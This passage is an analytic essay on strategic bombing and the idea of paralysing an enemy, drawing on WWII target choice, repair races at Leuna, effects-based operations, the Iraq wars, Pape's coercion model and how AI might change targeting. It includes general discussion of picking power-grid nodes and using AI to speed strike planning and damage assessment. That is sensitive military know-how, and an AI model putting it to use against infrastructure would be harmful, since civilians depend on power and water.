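| 45 stations of 100,000 kilowatts or more | almost 40% |
| 95 stations of 50,000 kilowatts or more | over 50% |

By Eaker's yardstick of 100 bombers per circle, attacking each of the 45 largest stations once would have taken 4,500 bomber flights if a single circle covered each station. The actual number would have been much higher, since stations need repeated attacks and only about 20% of the bombs aimed at precision targets landed within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. Even so, the campaign seems to have been within the Allies' capacity, since their bombers flew more than 1.4 million missions over Europe.

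The theory of the industrial web therefore failed partly because planners chose the wrong targets. They attacked an industry that could withstand the damage and spared electric power, which probably could not. AWPD-1 had ranked power first in 1941. The mistake came in 1943, when planners with more experts and more data revised the list.

That makes the theory look better than Schweinfurt did, but nobody tested the finding on electricity. The Survey's economists reached it by the planners' method, asking what depended on electricity and whether anything could replace it. They had much better information, including what the Germans themselves had feared, but they could not observe how German engineers would have responded if the power stations had been bombed. The engineers might have reserved power for arms factories and cut off homes.

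### The enemy as a machine

Barry Watts, an Air Force lieutenant colonel who had flown 100 missions over North Vietnam, thought the problem was more basic than a poor choice of targets. He argued in 1984 that American airmen treated war as a "vast engineering project," in which they could calculate results as precisely as the load on a bridge. AWPD-1 calculated that 6,834 bombers would destroy its 154 targets in six months of suitable weather, and presented this as a requirement that followed from the data.

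Watts compared this way of thinking to the physics of Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician who helped turn Newton's laws into a picture of the universe as a machine whose every movement follows from the last. He contrasted it with Clausewitz's idea of friction, the danger, exhaustion, uncertainty and chance that separate real war from war on paper. The enemy's decisions add to this friction. Haywood Hansell, who helped write AWPD-1, had acknowledged that the plan's reasoning was mechanistic in that it avoided the action and reaction of land battles.

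The most useful part of Watts is an idea he took from Thomas Fabyanic, an Air Force colonel, which he called collective risk. Fabyanic had found five assumptions behind the bombing plans:

- Half of a unit's bombers could fly on any given day.
- Five times the peacetime number of bombers would make up for poorer aim in combat.
- Peacetime tests had shown what bombs do to buildings.
- Well-flown formations could defend themselves at an acceptable cost.
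- Vital industries existed, and the enemy could not work around their loss.

Each assumption was plausible, and the second even looked cautious. The planners accepted an assumption if the arguments for it outweighed the doubts, then treated it as certain when they moved on to the next, but the remaining doubts accumulate. In the autumn of 1943 only about a third of the bombers flew on a given day, two thirds of the share the planners had assumed. If the other four factors had also reached only two thirds of their assumed values, and the shortfalls had multiplied, the bombers would have achieved about 13% of the planned effect.

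Watts also argued from physics and mathematics. Werner Heisenberg had shown limits to what anyone can measure about a particle, and Kurt Gödel had shown that no fixed set of axioms can prove every truth of arithmetic. Watts reasoned that if certainty is impossible in those fields, airmen should not expect it in war. This is the weaker half of his case, since Heisenberg's limits don't stop engineers from building sound bridges. The better reason to doubt a calculation about an enemy is that the enemy, unlike a bridge, can change his behavior to defeat it.

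Hansell read Watts's draft and strongly disagreed. He had written in 1972 that the 1941 plan could have worked if commanders had avoided diversions, kept aircraft production on schedule, concentrated on power, oil and transport, and obtained long-range escort fighters sooner. He may have been right about each, but all four had to go well together, which is the difficulty Fabyanic described.

### From factories to whole societies

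In the early 2000s US Joint Forces Command, which developed concepts and training for all the American services, turned effects-based operations into a formal planning procedure with two main tools. In system-of-systems analysis, staff drew an adversary's politics, armed forces, economy and society as nodes joined by links. In operational net assessment, they collected this knowledge and used it to connect possible actions with their expected effects.

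The method is recognizably the one from 1943, but the map is far more ambitious because it includes political decisions. An engineer can say what happens to a steel mill when someone cuts the cable from its power station, but whether a power cut would make a president give in is a guess about a person, even if both links appear as the same kind of line on the diagram.

Israel's armed forces had adopted effects-based ideas by the summer of 2006, when they fought Hezbollah, an armed movement in Lebanon. Mattis, in *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations*, cites a US Army study of that war by Matt Matthews. Matthews found that Israeli supporters of the concept had come to believe that precision air strikes on critical military systems could completely immobilize an enemy, with few or no ground troops needed. Their planning aimed to create a "cognitive perception of defeat"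 in Hezbollah. Thousands of Israeli officers who had to carry out the plans could not understand the vocabulary. Hezbollah kept firing rockets until the ceasefire.

Mattis called the result a defeat for Israel and named overreliance on the concept as one of the main causes. The case is limited evidence about paralyzing a state, though, because Hezbollah was not a government with a national grid and ministries to protect, and confusing orders would have hurt the Israeli army whatever theory they were based on.

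James Mattis, a Marine general, was at that time the head of Joint Forces Command. On August 14, 2008, according to Roosevelt in Defense Daily, he ordered his command to stop using, sponsoring or exporting the terms and concepts of effects-based operations and its two planning tools. He gave several reasons:

- The approach assumed a predictability that war does not allow, because an enemy has free will.
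- It required more knowledge of the enemy than anyone can have.
- It drew decisions upward into large headquarters, whose appetite for information kept growing.
- Its vocabulary confused American officers and their allies.

Mattis kept the analysis of nodes for choosing targets, and he accepted effects-based thinking for "closed systems," such as power grids, roads and railways, where planners can measure what a strike does. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bastardization of Airpower*, he repeated in February 2009 that the approach was sound against a power grid but had no place in "real war."

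Airmen replied that Mattis had blamed the idea for what his own command had done to it. In an article quoted by Small Wars Journal, Colonels Paul Carpenter and William Andrews wrote that Joint Forces Command had made a valuable concept unusable "by promising unattainable predictability" and tying it to deterministic computer models. They wanted Mattis to separate the useful parts from the rest. Joint Force Quarterly's *Focus on Land Warfare* (2009) published their article with a rebuttal by Paul Van Riper, who wrote in its title that there was no baby in the bathwater. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Deptula, the planner from the 1991 war, said he and Mattis agreed that the command's work in the early 2000s was not what the concept was about.

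The order applied only to Mattis's command, and the Air Force did not follow his lead. About five years later, the Air Force was preparing doctrine that endorsed an "effects-based approach to operations," according to *The Assault on EBO* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

The two sides were partly defending different things. Airmen quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Improvisation Won't Do It* believed the approach could have helped prevent the debacle in Iraq after 2003 by making commanders decide what outcome they wanted and what it would take. That is a good habit, and commanders can follow it without forecasting how an enemy will behave. A promise of paralysis requires such a forecast, because it depends on the claim that striking certain nodes will make a whole state stop working. Mattis attacked that claim, and Carpenter and Andrews also gave it up when they called such predictability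 unattainable.

### What AI changes

AI should help most with the closed systems. Even there, the Allied planners misjudged the German grid because they lacked information and computing power, both of which are now much easier to get. There are about 58 million ways to choose five stations from the 95 that the Survey counted, and an attacker with a good model of the grid could simulate every combination with ordinary software.

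Building the model is the harder job, and AI can help by combining satellite images, company accounts, equipment manuals and intercepted messages on a scale that no committee could manage. The best evidence about the German grid was in secret minutes and memoranda. An intelligence service with a large collection of these papers, and AI to read them, might have found the grid's weakness during the war. But it would first have had to obtain the papers, and AI helps with that only to the extent that it helps with spying.

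Two kinds of error would remain. The first comes from facts that exist before the attack but are hidden, such as a warehouse full of bearings or a factory that no one has found. More data can reduce this kind of error, but a model cannot rank a target that is missing from its list, as the Americans learned from Iraq's hidden nuclear sites in 1991. The second comes from facts that do not exist yet. When the bombers reached Schweinfurt, German engineers had not yet worked out many of the redesigns that would save bearings, so no archive could have held a record of them.

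An advocate of AI could reasonably reply that a capable model could play the part of the enemy's engineers and propose repairs and substitutes before the attack. The planners of 1943 apparently did too little of this. It would probably remove some bad targets from the list, but it would be less useful for finding a target with no workaround, because a workaround may exist even if the model doesn't find one. The defender may also have AI, along with better knowledge of its own warehouses.

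Another worry is that AI will repeat its users' assumptions. In *Military Operational Thinking in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Anders Sookermany and Thomas Slensvik, who teach military planning in Norway, argue that AI fits most easily with the American and British tradition of looking for an enemy's "center of gravity," the source of strength on which everything else depends. They expect AI to strengthen that habit. In their exercises, student teams that followed the standard template quickly arrived at similar answers, while teams that spent longer considering what kept the adversary going often reached quite different ones. The students worked without AI, so the exercises show how strongly a template can steer people. Sookermany and Slensvik infer that software designed around the template would steer them further.

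Srivatsan (2026), in *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement*, describes a loop in which planners build their doctrine into a system, the system learns from past data that agrees with the doctrine, and commanders accept its answers because they sound familiar. He is a retired Indian naval commander who founded an AI company. In his account, AI can produce the unlikely scenario, but the software gives it a low score and it ends up in an annex that nobody reads. He believes this happened before the 2026 war against Iran, when planners discounted the closing of the Strait of Hormuz. His explanation fits the events but is still a hypothesis, because he prints none of the systems' forecasts. Planners have also underestimated enemies in the same way without AI.

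*AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (Denzel, 2026) gives a first-hand account of campaign planning at US Forces Japan, where Denzel and his colleagues used the Maven Smart System with a Claude model. They asked the models to define the command's roles and missions. The answers were orderly and easy to defend, but each broke down at a different point, usually by favoring one role at the expense of another. Because a new version took almost no effort to produce, the planners could compare the failures and learn where the commander had to choose. Denzel complains that a tidy plan can hide that choice. His report is valuable, but it concerns how a headquarters describes its own work, which is a different problem from predicting how an enemy's economy or government will react to an attack.

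None of these writers cites a test of that ability, in which a model forecasts the effect of strikes on an enemy system and someone checks the forecast against what happened. Armed forces may have run such tests in secret. A public test could give a model only what the analysts knew in April 1943, ask it to rank Germany's industries, and compare its ranking with the Survey's findings, but a language model trained on ordinary books has probably read about Schweinfurt and could answer from memory. A fairer test would use events that have not happened yet. Before each storm season, for example, a model could predict which failures would black out a region and for how long. That would measure its grasp of closed systems, but an attacker, unlike a storm, chooses the next move after seeing how the engineers responded.

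## Repair and adaptation: how long the damage lasts

Repair crews start to undo the damage to a well-chosen target as soon as they reach it. An attacker who wants to paralyze a country has to keep its vital parts broken until the government gives in. Warden hoped that one large enough blow would leave nobody able to respond. If it doesn't, the result depends on whether the attacker can strike again faster than the defender can repair.

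### A race between strikes and repairs

Suppose that a power station works for *U* days on average before the attacker hits it again, and that engineers then need *D* days to repair it. Then:

share of time out of action = *D* ÷ (*D* + *U*)

| Repair time (*D*) | Working time before the next hit (*U*) | Share of time out of action | Hits per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 10 days | 75% | 9 |
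| 30 days | 5 days | 86% | 10 |
| 30 days | 1.6 days | 95% | 12 |
| 15 days | 5 days | 75% | 18 |

Keeping the station out of service 95% of the time instead of 75% takes only about a quarter more strikes. The hard part is noticing that the station is running again and hitting it within a day or two. An attacker who cannot tell when it is running could instead strike every 30 days, which would keep the station out permanently if each strike undid all the repair work since the last.

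The share of time the station is out depends only on the ratio of *D* to *U*. If AI halves the attacker's delay, the station is out 86% of the time, but if AI also halves the repair time, the figure falls back to 75%. AI that speeds up one side's work therefore matters much more than AI that speeds up both. With equal progress, though, the attacker in the last row needs twice as many strikes as in the first, and the defender twice as many repairs. The same arithmetic applies to a cyberattack, where the repair may be a software patch.

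The formula assumes that every hit stops all work and every repair restores it. *The topology of covert conflict*, a mathematical study of attacks on networks, divides recovery into replenishment, in which the defender replaces what it lost, and adaptation, in which it rearranges the network. The formula covers only replenishment, but a defender that learns from one hit and adapts well can reduce the effect of the next.

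### Twenty-two attacks on one plant

The Allied campaign against German synthetic oil in 1944 and 1945 is the best-documented case of a race between bombing and repair, and the strongest case for airpower that the American investigators found. Germany had little crude oil and made much of its fuel from coal. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945), Germany's only source of aviation gasoline was 13 synthetic plants, plus a small amount from three newer ones.

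Leuna was the largest of them. Smoke screens and the heaviest concentration of anti-aircraft guns in Europe protected it, and American crews considered it the most dangerous assignment of the air war. The Survey's account of the plant gives enough dates to measure *D* and *U* directly for the first five months:

| Bombers shut the plant (1944) | Production restarted | Days shut | Days running before the next shutdown |
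|---|---|---|---|
| May 12 | about May 22 | 10 | 6 |
| May 28 | June 3 | 6 | 34 |
| July 7 | July 9 | 2 | 11 |
| July 20 | July 23 | 3 | 5 |
| July 28 | October 14 | 78 | |

In the first eleven weeks the average repair took about five days and the plant then ran for 14, so it was shut only 27% of the time. That figure understates the damage, because the Germans were restarting a damaged plant and each time it reached a lower output before the bombers came back. It reached 75% of capacity in early July, 53% on July 19 and 35% on July 27.

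After July 28 the bombers attacked six more times before the plant could restart, never more than 26 days apart. It stayed shut for eleven weeks, then reached 28% of capacity in November. Six heavy attacks in November and December mostly failed because of bad weather. From January until nearly the end of the war, the plant ran at about 15% of capacity.

From the first attack to the end of the war, Leuna's production averaged 9% of capacity. Keeping it that low took 22 attacks, 6,552 bomber flights and 18,328 tons of bombs over a year. Leuna was one of sixteen plants, and the Allies dropped about 50% more bomb tonnage on it than on the ball-bearing plants at Schweinfurt.

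*BDA* (Ehlers 2005), a dissertation on bomb damage assessment, describes how British analysts studied photographs of the May 12 raid on Leuna. Bombs had hit all seven boiler houses and four of the five compressor houses. The analysts expected the plant to be shut for at least a month and to run at half its old output for another month, but admitted that they knew too little about German repair work to be sure. Some production resumed in about ten days.

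To keep up with repairs, the Allies set up a committee of British and American oil experts, which estimated each plant's condition every week and drew up a new list of targets. It used aerial photographs, advice from petroleum engineers and decoded German messages. Even so, Ehlers, drawing on the committee's bulletin, reports that Leuna was producing again by mid-August, while the Survey's investigators, who had the plant's records, reported that it was shut until October. Either the restart was too small for the investigators to count, or the analysts thought an idle plant was running. On August 29 the committee recommended the bombing schedule described above, in which important plants were attacked again without waiting for proof that they had restarted. This schedule reduces the effect of such mistakes.

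### Why the Germans lost the race over oil

Allied attacks cut monthly production at the synthetic plants from 310,000 tons to 107,000 in June and 17,000 in September, a total drop of about 95%. Aviation gasoline fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September.

The Germans tried hard to prevent this. Edmund Geilenberg, the official in charge of repairs, had first claim on men and materials and used as many as 350,000 workers. But synthetic oil plants were too large and complex to break up and move easily, and the underground replacements were still incomplete when the war ended. The Allies had also worn down the German fighter force in early 1944, which let their bombers keep returning.

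On May 30, 1944, Albert Speer, the armaments minister, wrote to Hitler that the only hope was "that the enemy has also got an Air Staff." He hoped the Allied staff was as bad at choosing economic targets as Germany's and would lose interest after a few raids. The Allies had done that before. In June 1943 American bombers closed the synthetic rubber plant at Hüls for a month, but nobody followed up, and the plant was back at 72% after three months and at full production after seven. In 1944 the American commander, Carl Spaatz, kept pressing for more attacks on oil.

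The shortage still took months to reach the front. Fuel consumption exceeded production from May, and the armed forces drew on their stocks for about six months. In December, German armored units attacked in the Ardennes with too little fuel, counting on capturing some, and many ran out. In February and March 1945 the Soviet army overran 1,200 German tanks that had no gasoline. This was about as close as any army in the European war came to literal paralysis, and it happened nine months or more after the first raid on Leuna.

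### Arms production rose under the bombs

The rest of German industry did far better for most of the war. Arms production roughly tripled under Speer between early 1942 and mid-1944, while the Allies were bombing Germany. That figure overstates his achievement, because his ministry measured from the start of his own term and counted goods made in occupied countries, but the increase was real. The German air force accepted 15,596 aircraft in 1942 and 39,807 in 1944.

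This is partly because most of the bombs fell late. The Allies dropped 150,700 tons on Germany in all of 1943 and 481,400 tons in the second half of 1944, more than six times as much per month. Germany also had spare capacity, which surprised the Survey's investigators. Factories could move work to idle machines, and foreign workers, many of them forced, cleared the rubble, so few people had to leave essential production.

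In the last week of February 1944, American bombers with fighter escort dropped 3,636 tons of bombs on German aircraft plants, and within weeks the Americans had hit every plant they knew of. The German air force still accepted more aircraft in March than in January. A special staff had split production into small units that were hard to bomb, and most of the machine tools had survived under the wrecked roofs. The Americans had also aimed at airframe factories, which had much more spare capacity than engine factories.

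But dispersal made production depend more on the railways, since a fighter built in twenty small workshops needs trains to bring its parts together. From September 1944 the Allies attacked the railways on a large scale, and weekly freight-car loadings fell from about 900,000 in August to 214,000 in early March 1945. The Survey called these attacks the decisive blow to the German economy. But total production held up fairly well through November, and tank output reached its wartime peak in December, five months after steel production had begun to fall, because factories were still using up steel and parts they already had.

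But high production did not mean that Germany could fight. Fighter deliveries peaked at 3,375 in September 1944, the same month aviation gasoline output fell to 5,000 tons, and only a minority of those planes appeared in combat. The investigators could not determine what happened to the rest.

### The argument over the Survey's verdict

People on both sides of the debate about airpower quote the same report. Its investigators concluded that "Allied air power was decisive in the war in Western Europe," and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airpower Was Decisive* (2009) took its title from that conclusion. They judged that Germany was approaching helplessness by the beginning of 1945, before the Allies had invaded its heartland, and that its armies would have had to stop fighting within a few months.

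But the report also contains evidence that airpower worked slowly and with heavy losses. The investigators found that no single attack had permanently stopped an indispensable industry, and wrote that "persistent re-attack was necessary." Over the whole air war, the Allies dropped almost 2.7 million tons of bombs, and the Americans and British lost more than 158,000 airmen. By the Survey's lowest estimate, the bombing killed 305,000 people in Germany. Allied troops overran the German armies in the field before the economic collapse had fully affected them.

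The two readings are compatible, because bombing can be decisive without being sufficient. The Allies had planned from the start to win by invading, and they used bombing to help the invasion succeed. Ehlers, who thinks the oil and railway campaigns were decisive, credits them with helping the armies on both fronts. A promise of paralysis requires bombing to be enough by itself. Nobody can test the prediction that Germany would soon have stopped fighting anyway.

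Historians have also disagreed about whether to trust the Survey. Gentile argues in *How Effective is Strategic Bombing?* that it is largely circular, because it rests on the same American ideas about bombing that it was supposed to evaluate. Meilinger (2001) replied, in a review with the same title, that it is hard to imagine men like Galbraith and Paul Nitze giving in to pressure to distort their findings. That is a good defense against a charge of dishonesty, but it does little to answer Gentile's charge of circularity, because honest investigators can share an assumption. If they assumed that bombing works by cutting war production, they would naturally rank the raids by that standard. This dispute matters little for Leuna, where the evidence consists of dates, tonnages and plant records.

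### Russian refineries in 2026

Ukraine has been running a similar campaign with long-range drones against Russian oil refineries. *Running on empty* (Voloshin, 2026) reported in August that Ukraine was targeting the components that are hardest to replace, and that repairs were falling behind new damage, partly because Russia depends on foreign parts under sanctions. In the formula, Ukraine was lengthening *D*. It was also trying to shorten *U* by tripling its production and procurement of long-range drones this year.

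Estimates of the damage to Russia's oil processing capacity differ. In October, Ukraine said it had knocked out over half, according to *Ukraine says its strikes have knocked out more than 51%...* (Stanovych, 2026). In November, two industry sources said that attacks since late October had cut capacity by about 30%, according to *Recent Ukrainian Attacks Have Reduced Russia's Oil Processing Capacity By 30%* (gCaptain, 2026). These figures may measure different things, because the capacity that drones have hit at some point can be much larger than the capacity out of action on a given day. Only the daily figure can be used to judge whether a country is short of fuel.

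If a refinery takes 60 days to repair, keeping 30% of capacity out means hitting each refinery again after it has run for 140 days, while keeping 95% out means hitting it again after about three days. A campaign can therefore do serious damage and still fall far short of paralysis. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's strikes on refineries revert Russian oil refining to past levels*, citing Bloomberg, reports that by December Russian refining was at its lowest since the late 1990s and the country was buying fuel abroad. Russia was still fighting, and those imports gave it a workaround that Germany lacked in 1944.

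### What AI could speed up

AI could do much of what the Allied oil committee did. In October 1944 bad weather left the committee unsure whether eight synthetic oil plants were working. Radar satellites can now take images through cloud, and software could compare each image with the last and flag the day when steam, heat or truck traffic returned. That would shorten the part of *U* that the attacker spends finding out whether a plant is working again.

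Better analysis would have helped less at Leuna than it seems, because it would not have supplied more bombers. The plant's longest run, 34 of the 56 days it worked before the end of July, came in June and early July, when the Allies needed most of their bombers to support the invasion of France. Large numbers of cheap drones might have made up the shortage, so the tripling of Ukraine's drone supply could matter more to the race between attack and repair than any improvement in software.

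AI could also help the defender's engineers decide what to fix first, find substitute parts, and reroute power or fuel around a broken section. It could help design and place decoys too. If half of the strikes in the first example hit decoys, the station would run for about 20 days between real hits instead of 10, and would be out 60% of the time instead of 75%. A defender can also fool damage analysts by leaving wreckage in place over a working plant. Iran's recovery of missile sites after the 2026 strikes suggests that a determined defender can still restore some of what it loses.

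AI helps most the side that spends more of its time on information work. It can make that work almost instant, but it does little to speed up delivering a transformer or welding a pipe. Suppose that 27 of the 30 repair days go on getting and fitting parts, and that the attacker spends eight of its ten days noticing the restart and planning the strike. If AI removes all the information work on both sides, the repair takes 27 days and the next strike comes two days after the restart, so the station is out 93% of the time instead of 75%. This supports the claim that AI favors the attacker, at least against large fixed plants whose parts are hard to replace.

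But if the attacker spends those eight days waiting for scarce missiles and two on noticing and planning, the same AI raises the figure only from 75% to 77%. An attacker with a large arsenal might start a war in the first situation and end up in the second as its stocks run down.

Defenders can also improve their odds before a war starts. *A Dynamic Game Approach to Strategic Design of Secure and Resilient Infrastructure* (2019) models a contest between the designer of a network and an attacker who wants to split it. The attacker has less reason to strike if the designer can restore the network well enough. If attacks are cheap, the designer has to spend more on protecting the network in advance. Cheap drones push defenders toward armor, burial and many small plants instead of a few big ones. Most of the 27 days in the example are spent waiting for parts. A country can shorten that wait without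 AI by stocking spare transformers and compressors.

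## Killing leaders and cutting communications

Spare transformers help only if somebody knows which substation has failed and can send a crew there. An attacker who kills a country's leaders, or cuts them off from everyone else, might slow every repair in the country at once. That would not by itself defeat the country, because deputies and backup telephones can take over and soldiers can keep fighting under old orders. Warden, who put leadership at the center of his rings, was able to plan a real campaign around the idea when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990.

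### Instant Thunder

General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded US forces in the Middle East, had almost no ground troops there and asked the Air Force for a plan. Warden briefed him eight days after the invasion. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Instant Thunder and the Roots of Desert Storm* (2026), Warden, who wanted to strike with full force from the start, chose the name Instant Thunder as a rebuke to Rolling Thunder, the gradually escalating bombing of North Vietnam.

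Warden's 84 targets included command posts, telephone exchanges, power stations, refineries and broadcasting transmitters, and the main purpose was to cut Saddam Hussein's control over the country. When Schwarzkopf asked how long the attacks would take, Warden answered "six to nine days," starting once about 500 aircraft were in place. Schwarzkopf liked the idea and later wrote that for his purposes "it was enough to silence Saddam."

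Warden argued against bombing the Iraqi troops in Kuwait because, in his theory, they would hardly matter once Baghdad had lost control of them. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted that army destroyed. Schwarzkopf asked what it would take to halve it before a ground attack. Lieutenant General Charles Horner, who would command the air war, heard the briefing in Riyadh and criticized it in detail. He still used much of it, and his staff adopted Warden's approach to choosing targets, as *The USAF in the Persian Gulf War* records. But they made the strikes on Iraq's vital centers the first of four phases. The others were to win control of the air over Kuwait, wear down the Iraqi army and support a ground offensive.

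The planners also considered killing Saddam. In September 1990 a group under Brigadier General Buster Glosson proposed "decapitation" as a way to change the government. According to Glosson, President George H. W. Bush made clear in October that removing Saddam could not be an objective. The planners also had practical doubts, because they believed Saddam seldom slept in the same place for more than a few nights and sometimes moved in the middle of the night. They settled for attacking his command system and his means of reaching the Iraqi people.

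### Two percent of the strikes

The bombing began on January 17, 1991, and lasted 43 days, with a ground offensive in the last four days. The Commonwealth Institute quotes Donald Rice, the Air Force secretary, who wrote afterward that "air power technology caught up with air power theory" in this war. Rice also commissioned the Gulf War Air Power Survey, directed by the historian Eliot Cohen, to assess the bombing of Iraq as the earlier survey had assessed the bombing of Germany. Cohen's team had detailed records of what coalition aircraft had done but, unlike Nitze and Galbraith, could not question enemy officials or read their files.

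By one count, nearly 850 of the more than 40,000 strikes in the whole war, or about 2%, were on leadership and communications, but 480 of them used guided weapons, which were scarce.

In the first nights, stealth bombers and cruise missiles hit telephone exchanges, transmitters and relay towers. Western firms had built much of the network, so the planners knew that the switching equipment in one large Baghdad exchange was on the top two floors, and the bombs struck there. By the end of the second week, the planners could see that the network had not collapsed. It had more spare routes than they had realized, and its fiber-optic lines and computerized switches were hard to disable.

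So the planners kept looking for other links to cut. They attacked cable vaults under relay towers and dropped the spans of two Baghdad bridges that they believed carried cables across the Tigris. The list of communications targets grew from 56 to 146. The planners hoped the Iraqis would switch to radios, which the coalition could intercept, but most Iraqi commanders obeyed their security rules and did not use them.

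The network had already survived its heaviest and most accurate attacks before political concerns restricted the planners, though an advocate of paralysis could say that 2% of the strikes was too few for a fair test. On February 13 two bombs hit the Al Firdos bunker in Baghdad, which the planners believed was a command post. Families were sheltering there at night. Iraqi officials said that 200 to 300 civilians died, more than 100 of them children. Strikes on leadership targets then fell sharply for a week, and Schwarzkopf began reviewing every target in downtown Baghdad himself.

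Saddam's orders kept getting through. On January 29, after twelve days of bombing, he sent Iraqi battalions across the Saudi border toward the town of Khafji. An armored division was supposed to follow, but coalition aircraft and troops broke up the attack within days. On February 25 he apparently sent his army in Kuwait a general order to withdraw. Bob Simon, an American television reporter in an Iraqi prison, heard his guards listening to Saddam's speeches on the radio.

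Cohen's team concluded that when the ground offensive began, the regime's ability to function was "neither paralyzed nor broken." They thought the bombing must have disrupted it, because officials had to move and use backup systems. They also thought Baghdad probably could no longer have directed a fast offensive. When Kurds and Shiites rebelled after the war, Saddam still had the forces to crush them. Without Iraqi records, the team could not estimate how close the regime had come to paralysis.

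An army sitting in trenches needs few orders, and the investigators judged that a small fraction of the prewar network was enough to direct it. Cutting communications does more harm to an army that has to maneuver, so the same damage might have more effect on a state in the middle of an invasion.

### Blackout and hidden sites

Nobody in the Second World War tested whether a modern country could function without electricity, though the coalition came close to doing so in Iraq. Its aircraft hit eleven power plants in the first two days, and by the end of the war almost 88% of Iraq's generating capacity was out of action or cut off from the grid. But Cohen's team found no hard evidence that the blackout hampered Iraq's leaders or turned people against them. Six weeks may have been too short for such effects to appear, and Iraq was fighting with weapons it already had.

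The bombs directly killed about 2,300 Iraqi civilians, according to an estimate by the environmental group Greenpeace. Critics of the bombing estimated that another 70,000 to 90,000 died between April and December 1991, mainly because the blackout left water and sewage plants without power. Intelligence analysts thought after the war that hitting as few as three large power plants at the same moment would probably have shut down the grid. Better modeling, which AI could provide, might have prevented much of that damage, but the blackout still would not have swayed Saddam.

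The planners also did not know about most of the nuclear program's sites. The target list on the eve of the war contained two, but United Nations inspectors later found more than twenty, sixteen of which they described as main facilities. During the war, damage assessors counted 16 of the 21 known nuclear, biological and chemical sites (76%) as destroyed. That count left out the sites the planners did not know about, and the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, later reported it alongside new information that put it in doubt.

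### Why the Iraqi army lost so badly

If Saddam's government kept functioning, something else must explain why his army lost so many tanks and killed so few of its enemies. In a 1996 article, *Victory Misunderstood*, the defense analyst Stephen Biddle argued that the cause was better weapons combined with poor Iraqi fighting, and that neither was enough alone.

Biddle studied the Battle of 73 Easting, in which a small American armored force destroyed much of a Republican Guard brigade. The Iraqis had piled sand in front of their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The sand could not stop a modern tank shell, and it showed the Americans where to aim. The Iraqis also had not posted lookouts far enough forward to warn of an attack. American crews with thermal sights could see through a sandstorm and exploit both mistakes at long range. In computer simulations of the battle, American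 losses rose sharply if either the Iraqis avoided their errors or the Americans lost their technical advantages.

Biddle also noted that US Marines attacked with older tanks that lacked thermal sights and still had very low losses, which is hard to explain if technology alone kept losses low. However, weeks of bombing had worn down the Iraqi troops, so technology may have caused some of their carelessness.

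This weakens Leopold Aschenbrenner's use of the Gulf War, because he credited the rout to the coalition's technological lead. If Biddle is right, the same lead would still be a large advantage against a competent army, but far more lives would be lost in using it. Aschenbrenner had China in mind as the rival, and Chinese officers have studied the 1991 war closely. Even a less advanced AI could advise a rival's battalion commanders to dig in their tanks and post lookouts.

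The Gulf War is not evidence that superintelligence would find mistakes in any army, including mistakes no human could see. Aschenbrenner could still argue that it would, and he might be right, but that would be a new claim.

### Fifty misses in 2003

The United States kept trying to target Saddam. In 1998 it bombed six of his palaces and dozens of other sites, but this did not meaningfully change his behavior, according to *Would Air Strikes Against Iran Work?*, a review of American air campaigns by the think tank CSIS. In 2003 the US government wanted him gone and no longer had the scruples George H. W. Bush had in 1990.

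According to Heinloo's *Operation Iraqi Freedom*, the air campaign opened on the night of March 19 with strikes on the ruling Ba'ath Party's leadership. The Americans had started early because intelligence placed Saddam at a farm complex in Baghdad, but he was not there. Common Dreams' *Don't Trust the Bombers on Iraq* (2014), a hostile account, describes the excitement in Washington about ending the war with one strike. On April 7, after another report of Saddam's whereabouts, a bomber hit a building in a residential district. The strike missed him and killed more than a dozen civilians.

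Human Rights Watch, which investigated the war's civilian deaths, counted 50 acknowledged strikes on senior Iraqi leaders, none of which killed its target. If the strikes were independent and each had a 6% chance of success, all 50 would have failed less than 5% of the time, so the real chance of success was probably lower than 6%.

The bombs were accurate, but they were aimed using inaccurate intelligence. Human Rights Watch found that the Americans often relied on signals from satellite phones, which located the phone only to within about 100 meters. That left an area larger than four soccer fields, and the phone might not be with its owner. AI could plausibly have helped here by combining the signals with images and informants' reports to narrow the area.

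The regime fell in three weeks because American troops drove into Baghdad. By the time soldiers found Saddam hiding near his hometown in December, an insurgency had begun that no one in Baghdad could call off.

### Why a government gives in

None of these strikes produced a concession, which is the part of the chain that Pape studied. In *Bombing to Win* (1996), he described a government's choice with a simple formula:

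value of resisting = *B* × *p*(*B*) − *C* × *p*(*C*)

*B* is what the government gains by holding out successfully, and *p*(*B*) is its chance of doing so. *C* is what resistance may cost, and *p*(*C*) is the chance of suffering that cost. A rational government gives in when *B* × *p*(*B*) is less than *C* × *p*(*C*). Three of Pape's four families of air strategy each change a different term. Punishment raises *C*, risk raises *p*(*C*), and denial lowers *p*(*B*).

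Suppose a government values its stake at 100 and thinks it has a 50% chance of keeping it and an 80% chance of suffering losses of 30. These invented numbers fit Pape's view that governments care a great deal about territory.

| What the bombing changes | Value of resisting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50 − 24 = 26 | Fights on |
| Punishment: cost rises from 30 to 50 | 50 − 40 = 10 | Fights on |
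| Risk: cost becomes certain | 50 − 30 = 20 | Fights on |
| Denial: chance of holding out falls from 50% to 20% | 20 − 24 = −4 | Gives in |

To succeed by punishment alone, the attacker would have to more than double the harm. Pape thought non-nuclear bombing rarely hurts a determined state that much. What the attacker demands also matters. Under the formula, a government that values its stake at 40 instead of 100 gives in before the attacker drops another bomb.

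Decapitation does not fit the formula neatly because it can bring in a new ruler who cares more or less about the stake than the old one did. Pape doubted the method because leaders are hard to find, nobody can be sure what a successor will do, and armies can keep fighting for some time on standing orders. The formula also leaves out what happens to a ruler after giving in. A leader who expects prison or execution has little reason to concede even when resistance is hopeless. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's idea that drone swarms could threaten every opposing leader with death, since the threat only works on leaders who believe that surrender will keep them alive.

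Warden replied in 1997 that Pape had undervalued decapitation and that many wars are about more than territory. Barry Watts, who had criticized airmen for treating war as engineering, thought Pape's reasoning was also too linear and left out chance and friction. Daniel Byman and Matthew Waxman argued that Pape gave bombing too little credit for strengthening other kinds of pressure.

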